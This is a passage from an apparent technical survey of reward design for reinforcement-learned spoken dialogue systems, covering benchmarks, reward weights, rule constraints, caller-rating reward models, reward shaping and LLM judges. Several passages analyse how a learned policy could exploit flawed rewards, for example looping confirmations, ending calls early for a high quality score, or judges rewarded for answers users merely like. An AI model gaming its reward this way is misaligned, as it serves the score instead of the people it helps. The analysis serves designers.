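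Simulation provides as many calls as a designer wants, but only from the types of caller that somebody has programmed. The 2017 benchmark includes "unfriendly" simulated users, who volunteer hardly any information. On the laptop task with a 15% error rate, the GP-SARSA algorithm's success rate was 39.5% with these users and 68.3% with standard users. The corresponding rates were 75.8% and 76.6% for eNAC, and 85.1% and 89.6% for the hand-written policy. Because each policy trained on the type of user it met in the test, these figures measure how well each algorithm learns to deal with difficult callers, not how a policy trained on cooperative callers would deal with them.

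In the benchmark's noise tests, policies trained without recognition errors did much worse when errors appeared, especially in the larger domains, while some policies trained with errors also did well without them. A designer who is unsure how noisy the telephone line will be should therefore probably train with more noise rather than less.

When a split by caller type shows that one policy does not suit everybody, Paek suggests two options. Designers can let the reward depend on the caller's type, or they can train a separate policy for each type and switch between them as the system becomes more certain of the caller's type. Both options need more training data, and the first also needs a state that records the type.

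### Scoring rival policies on the training calls

NJFun made random choices during training, so some of its calls happened to follow any given policy. To evaluate an alternative policy, Singh and colleagues averaged the rewards of the calls in which every random choice agreed with it. A designer can use this method to test a policy without building it or making new calls.

Evaluating a policy using only the recorded calls that match it requires many calls. A call with five random two-way choices has one chance in 32 of matching a given policy, so 311 such calls provide about ten matches. With ten choices, the chance is one in 1,024, and 311 calls will usually include no match. This is why the NJFun comparisons used so few calls per policy.

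Singh and colleagues call the resulting averages unbiased, but this is true only if every call contains the same number of choices. A call that runs into trouble contains more, since the system has to decide how to ask again, and each extra choice halves the call's chance of matching. Suppose half of a policy's calls involve four choices and succeed, while the other half involve six and fail. The true success rate is 50%, but the rate among matching calls would be 80%. Giving each matching call a weight of 2<sup>k</sup>, where k is its number of choices, removes the bias.

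The bias was probably small in NJFun. Singh and colleagues also scored policies with the estimated MDP, which uses all 311 calls and doesn't have this bias. For 1,000 random policies, they compared the MDP's score with the average over matching calls, and the best-fitting line had a slope close to 1 and an intercept close to 0. This agreement also supports their choice of state features, although both scores come from the same callers.

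Neither method can score an action that the system never took in training, such as saying goodbye in NJFun's first turn.

### Comparing with a hand-written manager

A hand-written manager gives designers a policy whose behaviour they already accept, and scoring it on the written reward helps to locate a fault. In the 2017 benchmark the hand-written policy earned the highest reward in all but three tasks. No learned policy succeeded more often in any task, and the closest result was a tie at 89.6% on Cambridge restaurants with a 30% error rate. The gap widened with the size of the domain:

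| Domain (average of six tasks) | Slots a caller can specify | Success, hand-written | Success, best algorithm | Reward, hand-written | Reward, best algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 3 | 96.5% | 94.4% | 11.5 | 11.3 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 6 | 90.8% | 81.7% | 9.2 | 6.9 |
| Laptops | 11 | 89.1% | 69.4% | 8.6 | 4.3 |

All the policies faced the same simulated callers and the same reward, so the algorithms had missed a better policy that existed. The problem was incomplete learning, and changing the reward would be the wrong fix. The researchers likewise conclude that the algorithms have difficulty with large state spaces. More training dialogues don't always help. The eNAC policies got worse in some tasks between 4,000 and 10,000 dialogues, and the researchers suspect this happened because they had tuned eNAC's settings for the shorter training.

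The policies that won the other three tasks were quicker but less successful. The comparison cannot show whether they were an improvement, because that depends on whether a success should be worth 20 turns. It also cannot reveal a fault that the hand-written manager shares.

The benchmark may also make hand-written managers look better than they are, because designers understand slot filling and database lookup well. In his 2010 chapter, Williams estimates that a designer's flow chart covers 100 to 1,000 situations, a tiny share of those that can arise.

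### Varying the weights

Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a better ratio than 20 to 1 between the success reward and the per-turn penalty. They note that if the success reward is too large, it does little to discourage irritating actions, such as the system repeating itself, as long as the call ends well. If it is too small, the system may offer unsuitable results before it has found out what the caller wants.

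The obvious way to choose is to train a policy for each set of weights and compare them, but every policy needs its own training dialogues. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the rewards for success and length separate and trains a single policy that works with any weights. Ultes and colleagues used

$$R = 40\, w_s \cdot \mathbb{1}_{\text{success}} - 2\, w_l\, T, \qquad w_s + w_l = 1$$

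Setting both weights to 0.5 gives the usual reward. If the turn penalty is rescaled to 1, a success weight of w<sub>s</sub> corresponds to a success reward of 20w<sub>s</sub>/(1 − w<sub>s</sub>), which is about 2.2 for a weight of 0.1 and 180 for a weight of 0.9.

The value function Q(b, a, w) takes the reward weights as an input, along with the belief and the action. Before each training dialogue, the program draws weights at random, then uses them to score the finished dialogue. The learning algorithm extends GP-SARSA, which estimates the value of an action from similar past situations. Ultes and colleagues included the weights in the similarity measure, so a dialogue scored with a success weight of 0.6 also provides information about a weight of 0.7.

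In one study, designers trained a policy on 3,000 simulated dialogues in each of six domains, with a 15% error rate. They tested it on 300 dialogues at each of nine success weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and averaged the results of five training runs. In every domain, the success rate rose with the success weight and then levelled off. The designers chose a weight by hand, considering call length as well as success rate. They picked one near the start of the plateau but not right at its edge, in case the curves were slightly inaccurate.

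Finally, they trained ordinary policies on 4,000 dialogues, once with the usual success reward of 20 and once with the selected one. The last column of the table gives the difference between the two policies' scores under the usual reward, calculated from their published success rates and dialogue lengths.

| Domain | Selected success reward | Success with 20 | Success with selected | Turns with 20 | Turns with selected | Change in usual reward |
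|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 14 | 88.8% | 86.2% | 6.4 | 6.3 | −0.4 |
| Cambridge hotels | 30 | 75.1% | 79.8% | 8.1 | 8.2 | +0.8 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 47 | 62.4% | 65.7% | 8.5 | 9.1 | +0.1 |
| San Francisco hotels | 30 | 66.7% | 69.4% | 8.0 | 8.0 | +0.5 |
| Televisions | 30 | 75.7% | 80.5% | 7.4 | 7.4 | +1.0 |
| Laptops | 47 | 44.6% | 54.6% | 7.5 | 8.7 | +0.8 |

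The corresponding success weights are 0.4 for Cambridge restaurants and, for the two San Francisco domains, 0.6 for a reward of 30 and 0.7 for a reward of 47. The paper's list of weights and its table of results assign the 0.6 and 0.7 to opposite San Francisco domains, so one of them contains an error.

Success rose by 2.7 to 10 percentage points in five domains, and calls became noticeably longer in only two of them. All the differences in success are statistically significant. Under the usual success reward of 20, an extra turn is worthwhile if it adds at least 5 points to the chance of success. The threshold falls to 3.3 points with a reward of 30 and to 2.1 with a reward of 47.

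The last column suggests that the new trade-off between success and dialogue length wasn't the main reason for the improvement. In four domains, the policy trained with a larger success reward scored clearly higher on the usual reward than the policy trained on the usual reward itself, so training on the usual reward had failed to find the better policy in 4,000 dialogues. A likely reason is that when about half of all calls fail, as in the laptop domain, the learner sees mostly turn penalties, and a larger success reward makes the successes stand out. Changing the weights can therefore fix incomplete learning as well as a wrong trade-off, and a designer can't tell from the success rate alone which one it fixed.

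In the Cambridge restaurants domain, the selected reward of 14 lowered success by 2.6 points and saved only a tenth of a turn, so the policy scored lower than the default one even on the reward it had trained on. When Ultes and colleagues trained separate policies for each weight as a check, the curves matched those of the multi-objective policy in almost every domain, but not in this one. They suspect the cause is that their model adds the effect of the weights to the effect of the belief, so a higher success weight changes the value of a question by the same amount however uncertain the system is. Checking is more useful when the system is uncertain. They suggest setting a minimum success weight, which would have prevented this poor choice of reward.

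The search took 3,000 dialogues per domain, compared with 9,000 for the separate policies, and a finer grid of weights would increase the saving. Designers still have to choose among the combinations of success and dialogue length that it finds. It cannot find a missing reward term, because the reward still counts only success and turns. All six experiments used simulated callers, so the weights are fitted to how long those callers tolerate questions.

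### Why one bad action is hard to change

Paek warned that a system's behaviour is very sensitive to the reward, and that it is hard to fix one odd action by adjusting the reward. He therefore expected most developers to accept the default reward without understanding how it governs the system, and later to be puzzled by what the system does. He thought they might be better off writing rules they understand.

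The arithmetic of the usual reward supports the second warning. Suppose a customer complains that the system asked callers to confirm a town when it was already 93% sure. With a turn penalty of 1, the system confirms when its belief is below 0.947, so the developer raises the penalty to 1.4, which lowers the threshold to about 0.925. This stops the unwanted question, but it also stops the system from confirming activities and times at the same level of belief. Any extra question is now worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by at least seven percentage points, instead of five. If the system is allowed to hang up, then with ten turns to go it will now do so when the chance of success is below 70%, instead of 50%.

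The developer could instead add a penalty only for confirming towns, but each such exception adds another number to set. If the exception depends on something the state doesn't include, the developer has to add a variable, and the system must relearn the entire policy.

The evidence that policies are very sensitive to the reward is mixed. After Ultes and colleagues' curves levelled off, increasing the success reward further hardly changed the success rate. In the laptop domain, raising that reward from 20 to 47 increased success by ten points. The benchmark's GP-SARSA policy, which used the usual reward and the same software package, error rate and number of dialogues, succeeded in 68.3% of laptop calls, 24 points more than the default policy of Ultes and colleagues. Other settings evidently mattered more than the weights. Pietquin's notebook system, however, behaved completely differently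 when he changed what the cost counted. A designer who has included the right terms probably has some latitude in weighting them, at least in tasks as simple as these.

Paek also notes that commercial developers largely preferred context-free grammars, which are explicit rules for the phrases a recogniser will accept, to statistical language models, which estimate from data how likely each sequence of words is. With a grammar, they could predict exactly what an edit would do. He expected them to defend their control over dialogue even more firmly, since dialogue is the part callers notice most. He thought only evidence that learned policies beat hand-written ones in every domain would persuade them to give it up, and the benchmark eleven years later fell far short of showing that.

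### What an explicit objective is good for

Paek nevertheless thought that reinforcement learning offered the best hope of automating dialogue management, partly because it makes clear what the system is optimising. Developers can also use the written objective to measure the effect of adding or removing a feature. If a customer insists on a change that lowers the score, the developer can show by how much. Even a developer who never installs the learned policy may get ideas from it for writing rules.

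A hand-written manager can also behave in ways nobody wanted, and without a stated objective it's harder to say how badly. Williams's 2010 chapter reproduces a call to a Carnegie Mellon University travel system, which asks for the caller's full name, recognises the answer as "Athens in Akron", and asks whether the caller means Athens in Georgia or in Greece. The caller says "neither", which the system recognises correctly, but it apologises for not having understood and asks again. The caller then picks Georgia, and the system starts to book a flight from Athens. A designer could fix this with a rule, but only after someone had found the problem. An objective that penalises wrong bookings would at least count such a call as a failure.

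Paek's two arguments are compatible if designers use the reward to compare policies and use something else to forbid particular actions. He suggests something similar himself, that developers could keep control of the decisions they care about and leave others, such as when to confirm, to a learned policy that many applications could share. He also notes that a learned policy edited by hand is no longer optimal for the data, but that this hardly matters to a developer who only wanted a reasonable first version. Two years later, in *Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning*, Paek and Pieraccini again asked how much practical benefit such methods offered application developers, this time from an industry perspective.

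### Rules that limit what a policy may do

Williams's dialler paper, also from 2008, gives a general method for combining rules with learning. He argues that businesses need guarantees, such as that a system will never print a ticket before asking where the caller is travelling from. He opposes enforcing such rules through the reward because doing so complicates the state, is an unfamiliar way for designers to express themselves, and creates only preferences where the designer wanted a prohibition. Even a very large penalty gives no guarantee if the system's belief is wrong or its learning is unfinished.

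In his method a hand-written controller runs alongside the POMDP. At each turn the controller looks at its own record of the call and nominates one or more allowed actions, and the system takes the nominated action with the highest learned value:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \,\in\, G(n)} Q(x, a)$$

Here n is the controller's record, G(n) is the set of actions the controller allows, and x is a short list of features drawn from both the belief and the record. The reward determines the choice of action only when the controller allows more than one, since otherwise the designer has already fixed it.

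The dialler's vocabulary contained the names of 50,000 employees. On the first turn, the system could only ask for a name. It could ask for a city only if the most likely name was ambiguous, and it could transfer the call only after trying to confirm the name. The reward was 20 for a correct transfer, −20 for a wrong one and −1 for each system action.

The rule requiring confirmation before a transfer overrides the reward. By the threshold formula, this reward favours transferring without confirmation once the belief is above about 0.974. At a belief of 0.99, confirming lowers the expected reward by about 0.6. A designer might well accept that loss to avoid connecting callers to the wrong person, but the reward then no longer fully describes what the designer wants.

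Williams compared the combined system with an unrestricted POMDP and with the existing hand-written dialler, using 10 to 10,000 simulated training dialogues and ten runs for each number. With enough training, both learned systems completed about the same share of calls, so the rules did not measurably reduce completion. Both completed more calls than the hand-written system, and calls lasted about four system turns with all three. The combined system needed far fewer training dialogues than the unrestricted one to reach this level, and its results varied less between runs. But Williams trained and tested the policies on the same simulated callers, so the comparison is weak evidence about real ones. He installed one of the policies on AT&T's internal telephone system, next to the hand-written version, and had only started to collect data on its use.

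He also notes that the learned values depend only on the features in x, while the allowed actions depend on the controller's full record. Two calls can therefore have the same features even though the rules permit different next steps, and the value estimates may be wrong for both.

The 2017 benchmark tests rules of this kind separately, because its builders switched off the action masks in some tasks. These are the success rates without recognition errors in the two larger domains:

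| Algorithm | San Francisco, with masks | San Francisco, without | Laptops, with masks | Laptops, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP-SARSA | 96.1% | 91.9% | 89.1% | 82.3% |
| eNAC | 94.0% | 65.6% | 91.4% | 55.1% |
| A2C | 58.3% | 45.5% | 57.1% | 26.8% |
| Deep Q-network | 65.0% | 84.3% | 70.1% | 74.5% |

Masks helped three of the algorithms, as expected, since they leave fewer actions to try. The deep Q-network did better without them, including at a 15% error rate. The builders describe this algorithm as highly unstable in larger domains, so the result may be due more to the algorithm than to the masks. They also warn that badly designed masks can lead to worse policies.

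Rules can only block behaviour that somebody has foreseen. Schatzmann and colleagues trained flight-booking policies under fixed rules against senseless actions, and the policies still learned to ask for four slots at once. Once designers discover such behaviour, they can quickly write and easily check a rule against it, and the rule leaves the policy's other choices open. But the rule does not change the reward or the simulated callers that produced the behaviour, so the policy may learn another way to exploit them in the next round of training.

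## Rewards estimated from callers' judgements

Most of the rewards described so far depend on whether the call succeeded. In a trial, the experimenters write each caller's task, so a program can compare the system's answer with the instructions. In simulation, a program samples the caller's goal, so the goal is also known. But when people call a service of their own accord, only they know what they wanted. A designer who wants to train the system on its real callers has to ask them whether the call succeeded, or estimate this from the call.

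### Asking the caller

Callers' reports turned out to be unreliable. *Reward estimation for dialogue policy optimisation* (Su, Gašić and Young, 2018) gives the example of a paid test caller who was supposed to get a restaurant's telephone number but forgot to ask for it. The caller's own verdict then disagrees with a check against the task. Some paid callers also worry that a bad report will affect their payment. Real callers have no set task to forget, but they often hang up once they have the information, and those who stay to answer may be too polite to complain.

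Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Real Users*, estimate that paid callers depart from their task at least 20% of the time. Their Cambridge group had dealt with this by training only on calls where the caller's report agreed with a comparison of the call against the set task. In one trial, the group needed about 850 calls to get 500 usable ones. The method also requires a set task, so it can't be used on a public service.

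Unreliable reports slow learning and also distort the reward. Suppose one report in five is wrong, whatever happened in the call, and the system receives the usual reward of 20 for a reported success and −1 per turn. A call that succeeds with probability p then earns an average of 20 × (0.2 + 0.6p), or 4 + 12p, before the turn penalties. The average difference in reward between success and failure falls from 20 to 12, so an extra question must raise the chance of success by 8.3 percentage points to be worth asking, instead of 5. The system is therefore trained to favour shorter calls more than the designer specified.

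### A network that predicts success

In 2015, Su and colleagues addressed this by training a neural network to judge the call in the caller's place. The network is recurrent, meaning it reads the call one turn at a time and keeps a running summary. For each turn it receives 617 numbers that encode the caller's most likely utterance type, the system's full belief, the system's action and the turn number. At the end it estimates the probability that the call succeeded, and the system receives the reward of 20 for success if that probability is above one half.

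The network learned from simulated calls, where the goal is known. The researchers had reason to expect it to work with real callers too. A simulated caller states all its requirements, so the system completes the task exactly when it gives the caller everything they asked for. A network trained on such calls should learn to detect whether callers got what they asked for, which is what matters with real callers. It should therefore count the call with the forgotten telephone number as a success. With 18,000 training calls, it labelled more than 93% of new simulated calls correctly, and it was reasonably accurate even with 1,000.

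The researchers then trained six policies for the Cambridge restaurant service with paid callers, three using the network's estimates of success and three using an older method that discards some calls. Each policy learned from 500 calls, but the older method had to collect about 850 to get them. In 600 further calls, 89.5% of callers reported success with the network-trained policies and 84.9% with the others. The difference could easily be chance (p is about 0.1), so the trial shows that the network did no worse while using every call. The researchers relied on callers' reports, which they consider unreliable, because comparison with the set task was even less reliable. The reports are acceptable for comparing the two systems, since both are subject to the same errors, but the absolute success rates are doubtful.

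The network has two weaknesses that this trial could hardly reveal. It receives the system's belief about what the caller wanted, which may be wrong. If the recogniser confidently hears "Indian" for "Italian" and the caller gives up without protest, the features look like those of a successful call. The other weakness comes from the simulated callers, whose failed calls mostly ran to the limit of 30 turns. Failed calls with people ended at every length, because people hang up when they lose patience. Since the turn number is one of its inputs, a network trained in simulation might treat a short call as a sign of success. Su and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

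### Asking only when unsure

Their later method drops the simulated labels and learns from callers' reports, but it asks for few of them and allows for mistakes. It needs a way to compare calls of different lengths. One network compresses each call into 64 numbers, and another tries to rebuild the call from them, so this step needs no ratings at all. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a new case from its similarity to earlier ones, then estimates the probability that the call succeeded. For two calls with summaries d and d′, the similarity is

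$$k(d,d') = p^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d-d'\rVert^2}{2l^2}\right) + \sigma_n^2\,\mathbb{1}_{d=d'}$$

The first term is large when the summaries are close, so similar calls get similar predictions, and p and l set how strongly and how far each rating influences other predictions. The second term allows for noise in each rating, so one mistaken rating doesn't outweigh the ratings of similar calls.

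The system asks for the caller's judgement only when the estimated probability lies in a band around one half. The band starts at 0–1, so the system asks every caller at first, and narrows to 0.15–0.85 over the first 50 calls. When the system asks, the caller's answer becomes the reward and updates the model. Otherwise, the model's prediction becomes the reward.

The researchers trained three policies this way, with paid callers, and compared them with policies trained on every caller's report and policies trained on the neural network's verdict:

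| Callers reporting success | Network's verdict | Every caller's report | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training calls 400 to 500 | 89.0% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Training calls 500 to 850 | – | 87.1% | 90.9% |
| Callers asked in 850 calls | – | 850 | about 150 |

The three methods were indistinguishable at first. In the longer run, the Gaussian process did significantly better than the method that used every report, probably because it allowed for noise. Asking fewer people did not reduce success and may have increased it.

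The reward model was less accurate than these results suggest. The system asked about 454 of the 2,550 calls made across the three policies. In the remaining 2,096, the prediction alone determined the reward, and callers rated 204 of these calls as failures. The model correctly predicted only 52% of those failures, so about 98 failed calls earned the full 20. Its overall accuracy was 95%, but labelling every call a success would have been 90% accurate.

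Some of the 98 may be callers' mistakes, and Su and colleagues attribute the misses to the scarcity of failures in the training calls. Still, if the missed failures were spread evenly, the difference between success and failure on these calls was worth about 10 on average instead of 20, which doubles the turn penalty relative to that difference. The misses are also hard to correct, because they occur when the model is confident and the system doesn't ask the caller. A policy that drifted towards such calls would keep earning 20 for each.

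### Spreading one rating over a call

Both methods give a single judgement at the end of the call, so the algorithm has to work out which turns contributed to it. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012), in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, tried to divide a rating among the stages of the call. Their system booked technician visits for people with telephone faults. Its only decisions were about speech style (neutral, calm or dynamic), and no expert could have said which style was right. The researchers had 740 calls, each of which the user had rated from −1 to 1 in a questionnaire.

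El Asri and colleagues summarised each call as a path through nine states, such as "the system asks for a date" or "no appointment made", and tried two ways of assigning rewards. One estimates how highly users rated calls that passed through each state, and rewards each step by the change in that value. The other fits a reward to every possible step so that the rewards in a call add up as closely as possible to the user's rating. On 200 calls held back for testing, the two methods' estimates were off by 0.31 and 0.29 on average. When they replaced the ratings with a formula based on completion, time-outs, rejections and turns, the errors fell to 0.03 and 0.07. The methods can therefore recover a rating well if the state contains what the rating depends on.

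Real ratings depended on things that the dialogue state did not record. Both methods at first misjudged every call in which the user hung up, because no state recorded hang-ups, so El Asri and colleagues added one. Some calls with very low ratings also received high rewards, because the users had accepted an appointment other than the one in their instructions and the state recorded only that the system had made a booking. If eight bookings in ten are right, with a rating of 0.8, and two are wrong, with a rating of −0.6, the state "appointment booked" has a value of 0.52, which is too low for the good calls and far too high for the bad ones. A system trained on this value would gain as much from persuading a user to accept the wrong appointment as from finding the right one. The researchers had not yet trained a policy, so this remained a risk. They noticed it by plotting the learned rewards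 of 50 calls against the users' ratings and examining the worst mismatches.

### Rating the quality of each turn

Interaction quality, a measure that Schmitt and Ultes developed, sidesteps the question of the caller's goal. Experts listen to recorded calls and rate the quality of the conversation up to each turn, from 5 (satisfied) down to 1 (extremely unsatisfied). A model then learns to predict the ratings from the log. Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, used 200 calls to Let's Go, the Pittsburgh bus line, with three experts rating each turn. Their model has 16 inputs, none of which concern buses. They include the recogniser's confidence, the number of rejections, and whether the system has just repeated its question. The reward replaces success with the predicted quality at the end of the call:

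$$R = 5\,(iq - 1) - T$$

The best rating is worth 20 and the worst 0, as in the usual reward, and each point in between is worth five turns.

The model picked the exact rating with an average recall of 0.55 across the five ratings, against 0.69 for a human expert, and it was within one point 89% of the time. Under the formula used by Ultes and colleagues, one point is worth as much as 25 percentage points of success under the usual reward, although they think an error of that size matters little. Random errors would average out over many calls, but a policy can exploit consistent ones. The recall of 0.55 was also too high, because turns from the same call could appear in both the training and the test data. In *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs and the Impact on Dialogue Policy Learning*, Ultes (2020) kept each call's turns in one set, and the old model's recall fell to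 0.44. A new recurrent model reached 0.54, compared with 0.75 when calls could be split between the sets.

Two calls from Ultes and colleagues' trial with paid callers show what this reward adds. In one, from a policy trained on task success, the caller asks for expensive European food. The system repeats its greeting, asks for the price range three times in a row, and finally names a café. The call counts as a success and earns 20 − 7 = 13 under the usual reward. In the other, from a policy trained on interaction quality, the system asks for one unnecessary confirmation and finds a restaurant in six turns. The usual reward gives this call only one point more, 14. The estimated quality was 1 for the first call and 4 for the second, so the quality reward gives them −7 and 9. Policies trained on the quality reward repeated themselves less, probably because repetition is one of the inputs to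 the model that estimates quality, and nobody had to choose a weight for a repetition penalty, which the usual reward lacks.

### Did success fall?

The quality reward contains no term for success, so training on it could in principle produce a policy that does not complete the caller's task. In simulation, Ultes and colleagues trained policies on both rewards in six domains at three error rates, with 1,000 training calls each. The table gives averages over the six domains. The last two columns show how both sets of policies scored on the usual reward.

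| Error rate | Success, trained on success | Success, trained on quality | Turns, trained on success | Turns, trained on quality | Usual reward, trained on success | Usual reward, trained on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2% | 92.5% | 5.8 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 12.9 |
| 15% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 7.2 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| 30% | 59.5% | 55.2% | 8.2 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Success fell slightly on average and more with noise. Four of the 18 comparisons showed a significant drop, the largest from 79% to 66% for Cambridge hotels at a 15% error rate, and none showed a significant rise. But calls also became shorter, which roughly made up for the lower success under the usual reward. The quality-trained policies scored about as well on that reward as the policies trained on it.

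Noise makes the trade-off worse, as Ultes and colleagues explain. On a noisy line, callers give low ratings both to failed calls and to successful calls full of misrecognitions. The reward then differs little between the two, so training favours success less strongly. Ultes and colleagues suggest combining success and satisfaction in one reward, which would again require an estimate of success.

Ultes's improved model did better. Across five of the domains, without noise, its policies succeeded as often as policies trained on task success (98%), and at each of the two higher error rates they succeeded one percentage point less often. The largest single drop was six points. The setup seems to matter more than the reward. With the same learning algorithm, the same number of calls and the usual reward, success on the laptop task at 30% errors was 45% in the 2017 test and 80% in the 2020 test.

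Success rates also rose in two other simulated tests. Ultes, Miehle and Minker (2017), in *On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning*, gave a reward of 20 if the final quality was at least 4. Their bus policies succeeded in 56.3% of calls, against 45.4% for policies trained on success, but the five runs of each varied so much that the difference is not significant. *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?* used a network that takes the words of the conversation as input. In a bus task with six constraints, success rose from 81% to 97% and calls shortened from 11 turns to 8.9. These rewards may have increased success without including it because a graded rating separates a bad failure from a near miss, while the usual reward gives a learner that keeps failing only turn penalties.

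Policies trained with the same network on Cambridge restaurants succeeded in 44% of calls, compared with 99% with the usual reward, and the result varied widely between runs. The network had learned to recognise satisfactory calls from 400 conversations about buses, and callers use different words when they ask about restaurants. The 16-input model carried over far better because repeated questions annoy callers whatever the subject.

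The evidence from real people is limited to one trial, in which paid callers used the Cambridge restaurant service. Ultes and colleagues trained two policies on each of three rewards: success, estimated quality, and the caller's own satisfaction rating on a six-point scale. Success rates were about the same for all three, but callers were slightly happier with the policies trained on quality or on their own ratings than with those trained on success. Ultes and Maier (2021) reach the same conclusion in a longer account of this work, *User Satisfaction Reward Estimation Across Domains*.

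The reward could still favour an unwanted policy of ending the call after one polite turn, since an expert rating such a call has little to criticise. If the model gave it a 4, the reward would be 15 − 1 = 14, more than the 13 for a flawless seven-turn call rated 5. The success rates show that the policies in these trials did not do this, but the formula does not prevent it, and a designer would be wise to forbid early goodbyes with a rule.

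### Quality ratings in commercial services

Stoyanchev, Maiti and Bangalore, in *Predicting Interaction Quality in Customer Service Dialogs*, tested whether the method carries over from bus enquiries to customer-service systems that companies were using. They had 120 calls rated turn by turn, 60 about devices and 60 about hospitality. Pairs of raters agreed about as well as the experts had on the bus calls. A model trained only on bus calls had a rank correlation with the ratings of 0.50 for devices and 0.37 for hospitality. Models trained on calls about the same subject reached 0.53 and 0.57.

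Those are fair results for monitoring a call centre, but the model would be riskier as a reward. The average rating was above 4, and the raters gave a 1 or a 2 to only about 20 of some 400 turns in the devices calls, so the model had few examples of bad calls to learn from. The researchers also fitted a linear regression to see which measures mattered. In both subjects, quality was higher when a larger share of utterances was rejected, and lower when the recogniser's average confidence was higher. As with the plus sign on rejections in ELVIS's reward, the likely cause is that the measures overlap, since the equation also includes the share of successful recognitions. An analyst can disregard these signs, but a policy trained on the equation would have an incentive to reject more of what callers say.

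### Adding to a reward without changing its aim

Designers can also leave the reward itself alone and use a learned estimate as a hint to the algorithm. The usual reward gives the learner almost no information until the call ends, so it has to try many poor sequences of turns before it finds a good one. Reward shaping adds a signal F at each turn to guide the learner, but a careless choice of F changes the goal. In the Lambertville example, where each turn loses 1 point, the system submits at a belief of 0.97 because submitting is worth 9.4 and confirming 8.97. A designer who wants the system to learn confirmation sooner might add a bonus of 1 for each confirmation. Confirming is then worth 9.97, and the system checks every value however sure it is. With a bonus of 1.5, each confirmation gains a net 0.5 points, so the best policy keeps confirming the same town until the call reaches its turn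 limit.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that one kind of addition is safe, and later work extended the result to POMDPs. The designer chooses a potential φ, a number for how promising each belief is, and adds the change in it:

$$F(b_t, a, b_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\phi(b_{t+1}) - \phi(b_t)$$

Over a whole call, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything in the middle cancels:

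$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T \phi(b_T) - \phi(b_0)$$

If the potential is zero when the call ends, the additions total −φ(b₀) whatever the system does, so they don't change how policies rank or which one is optimal. In the example, the potential could be 1 once the caller has confirmed the town and 0 otherwise. The system would then gain 1 at the confirmation and lose it again on submitting. A learner would be rewarded earlier, but confirming would still be worth 8.97 in total.

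The state values of El Asri and colleagues have the same form but no such guarantee, because the last state keeps its value and there is no other underlying reward. The total reward therefore depends only on the state in which the call ends, and maximising it is the system's goal.

In *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) used a recurrent neural network's output at each turn as the potential φ. They trained the network on simulated calls so that its outputs add up to each call's total reward. This is a slightly strange choice, since a turn's contribution to the reward isn't the same as how promising the call looks at that point. But the guarantee holds for any potential, and a poor one only slows learning. In simulation, policies learned faster with this shaping than without it, and faster than with a hand-made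 potential that required knowledge of the caller's task. Over 400 calls with paid callers, the shaped policies were ahead early on.

The guarantee covers only the policy that learning would eventually reach. A system deployed after 400 calls hasn't reached it, so two different potentials may still produce different systems for callers. The designer should also judge the result on the plain reward, because the shaped total includes shaping rewards unrelated to how well the call went.

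### Rewards for neural and language-model agents

Later researchers replaced more of the reward with neural networks. According to the survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), Liu and Lane trained one network to tell human dialogues from the system's and rewarded the policy for being mistaken for a human. This method needs recordings of people but no ratings or goal. However, human operators hear better than the system and rarely need to check what a caller said, so on a noisy line the most human-looking policy would confirm too little. Su, Gašić and Young similarly object to inferring rewards from hidden operators, because there is no reason to assume that the operators choose well, particularly when recognition is poor.

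*Guided Dialog Policy Learning* (2019) trained a reward that scores every turn of conversations covering several tasks, such as booking a restaurant and then a train. The paper plots this reward over one conversation with a simulated user. The reward starts low, jumps when the system books the restaurant, climbs through the train booking and ends at its highest. On average, it was positive for conversations that met all the paper's measures of success and negative for the others. The plot shows a good conversation with a high score, which is reassuring, but finding out what a policy could exploit would require looking for bad conversations with high scores.

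Assistants built on large language models are often trained on a reward of this type, with a second model scoring the text. Suh and colleagues did this in a 2026 experiment on simulated users, keeping the judges the same throughout. In ordinary development, the judge, the simulated user and the assistant may all change between versions, and any of these changes could raise the score without benefiting people.

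These judges also face the problem Su and colleagues met with paid callers, that people can be satisfied with a wrong answer. Callers to a restaurant line find out whether the place is open when they arrive, but the programmers in the 2026 Copilot study mostly approved of answers that experts judged poor. Asking them more often, or only when the model was unsure, would not have helped. For tasks like these, the reward needs a check that doesn't depend on the user's opinion.

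### When the reward is no longer a formula

With the usual reward, a designer can calculate before training when a question is worth asking and when the system will give up. With a learned reward, only some of this can be calculated. In the interaction-quality reward, the designer can still see from the outer formula that a point of quality is worth five turns, but not how many repeated questions lose a point, because that depends on the learned model. The designer can test this by deleting a repeated question from a logged call and scoring the call again, which is quite practical with 16 inputs. With a network that takes the words as input, there are too many possible changes to test.

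A learned reward also makes things harder for Paek's developer, whose customer complains about one odd action. Adjusting the turn penalty was crude, but the developer could calculate its effects. To change a learned reward, the developer has to collect new ratings and retrain the model, with no guarantee that the odd action will then score lower.

Estimating rewards also makes measurements less meaningful. Ultes measured average satisfaction with the same models that had supplied the rewards, so policies trained on those models were bound to score better. The Gaussian process keeps learning during training, so the same call can earn 20 one week and 0 another. Comparing two policies then requires a frozen copy of the model or a measure that neither policy was trained on.

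An estimated reward works on calls from people whose goals nobody wrote down, and it can include annoyances that designers would have forgotten to list. Whether it is worth using depends on how often designers compare it with callers' own judgements. Su and colleagues knew about the 98 missed failures only because their paid callers had rated every call. A real service that asked callers only in doubtful cases would not have found them. Also asking 5% of callers in the cases it was sure about would have added about 105 questions across the 2,550 calls and found around five of the missed failures.
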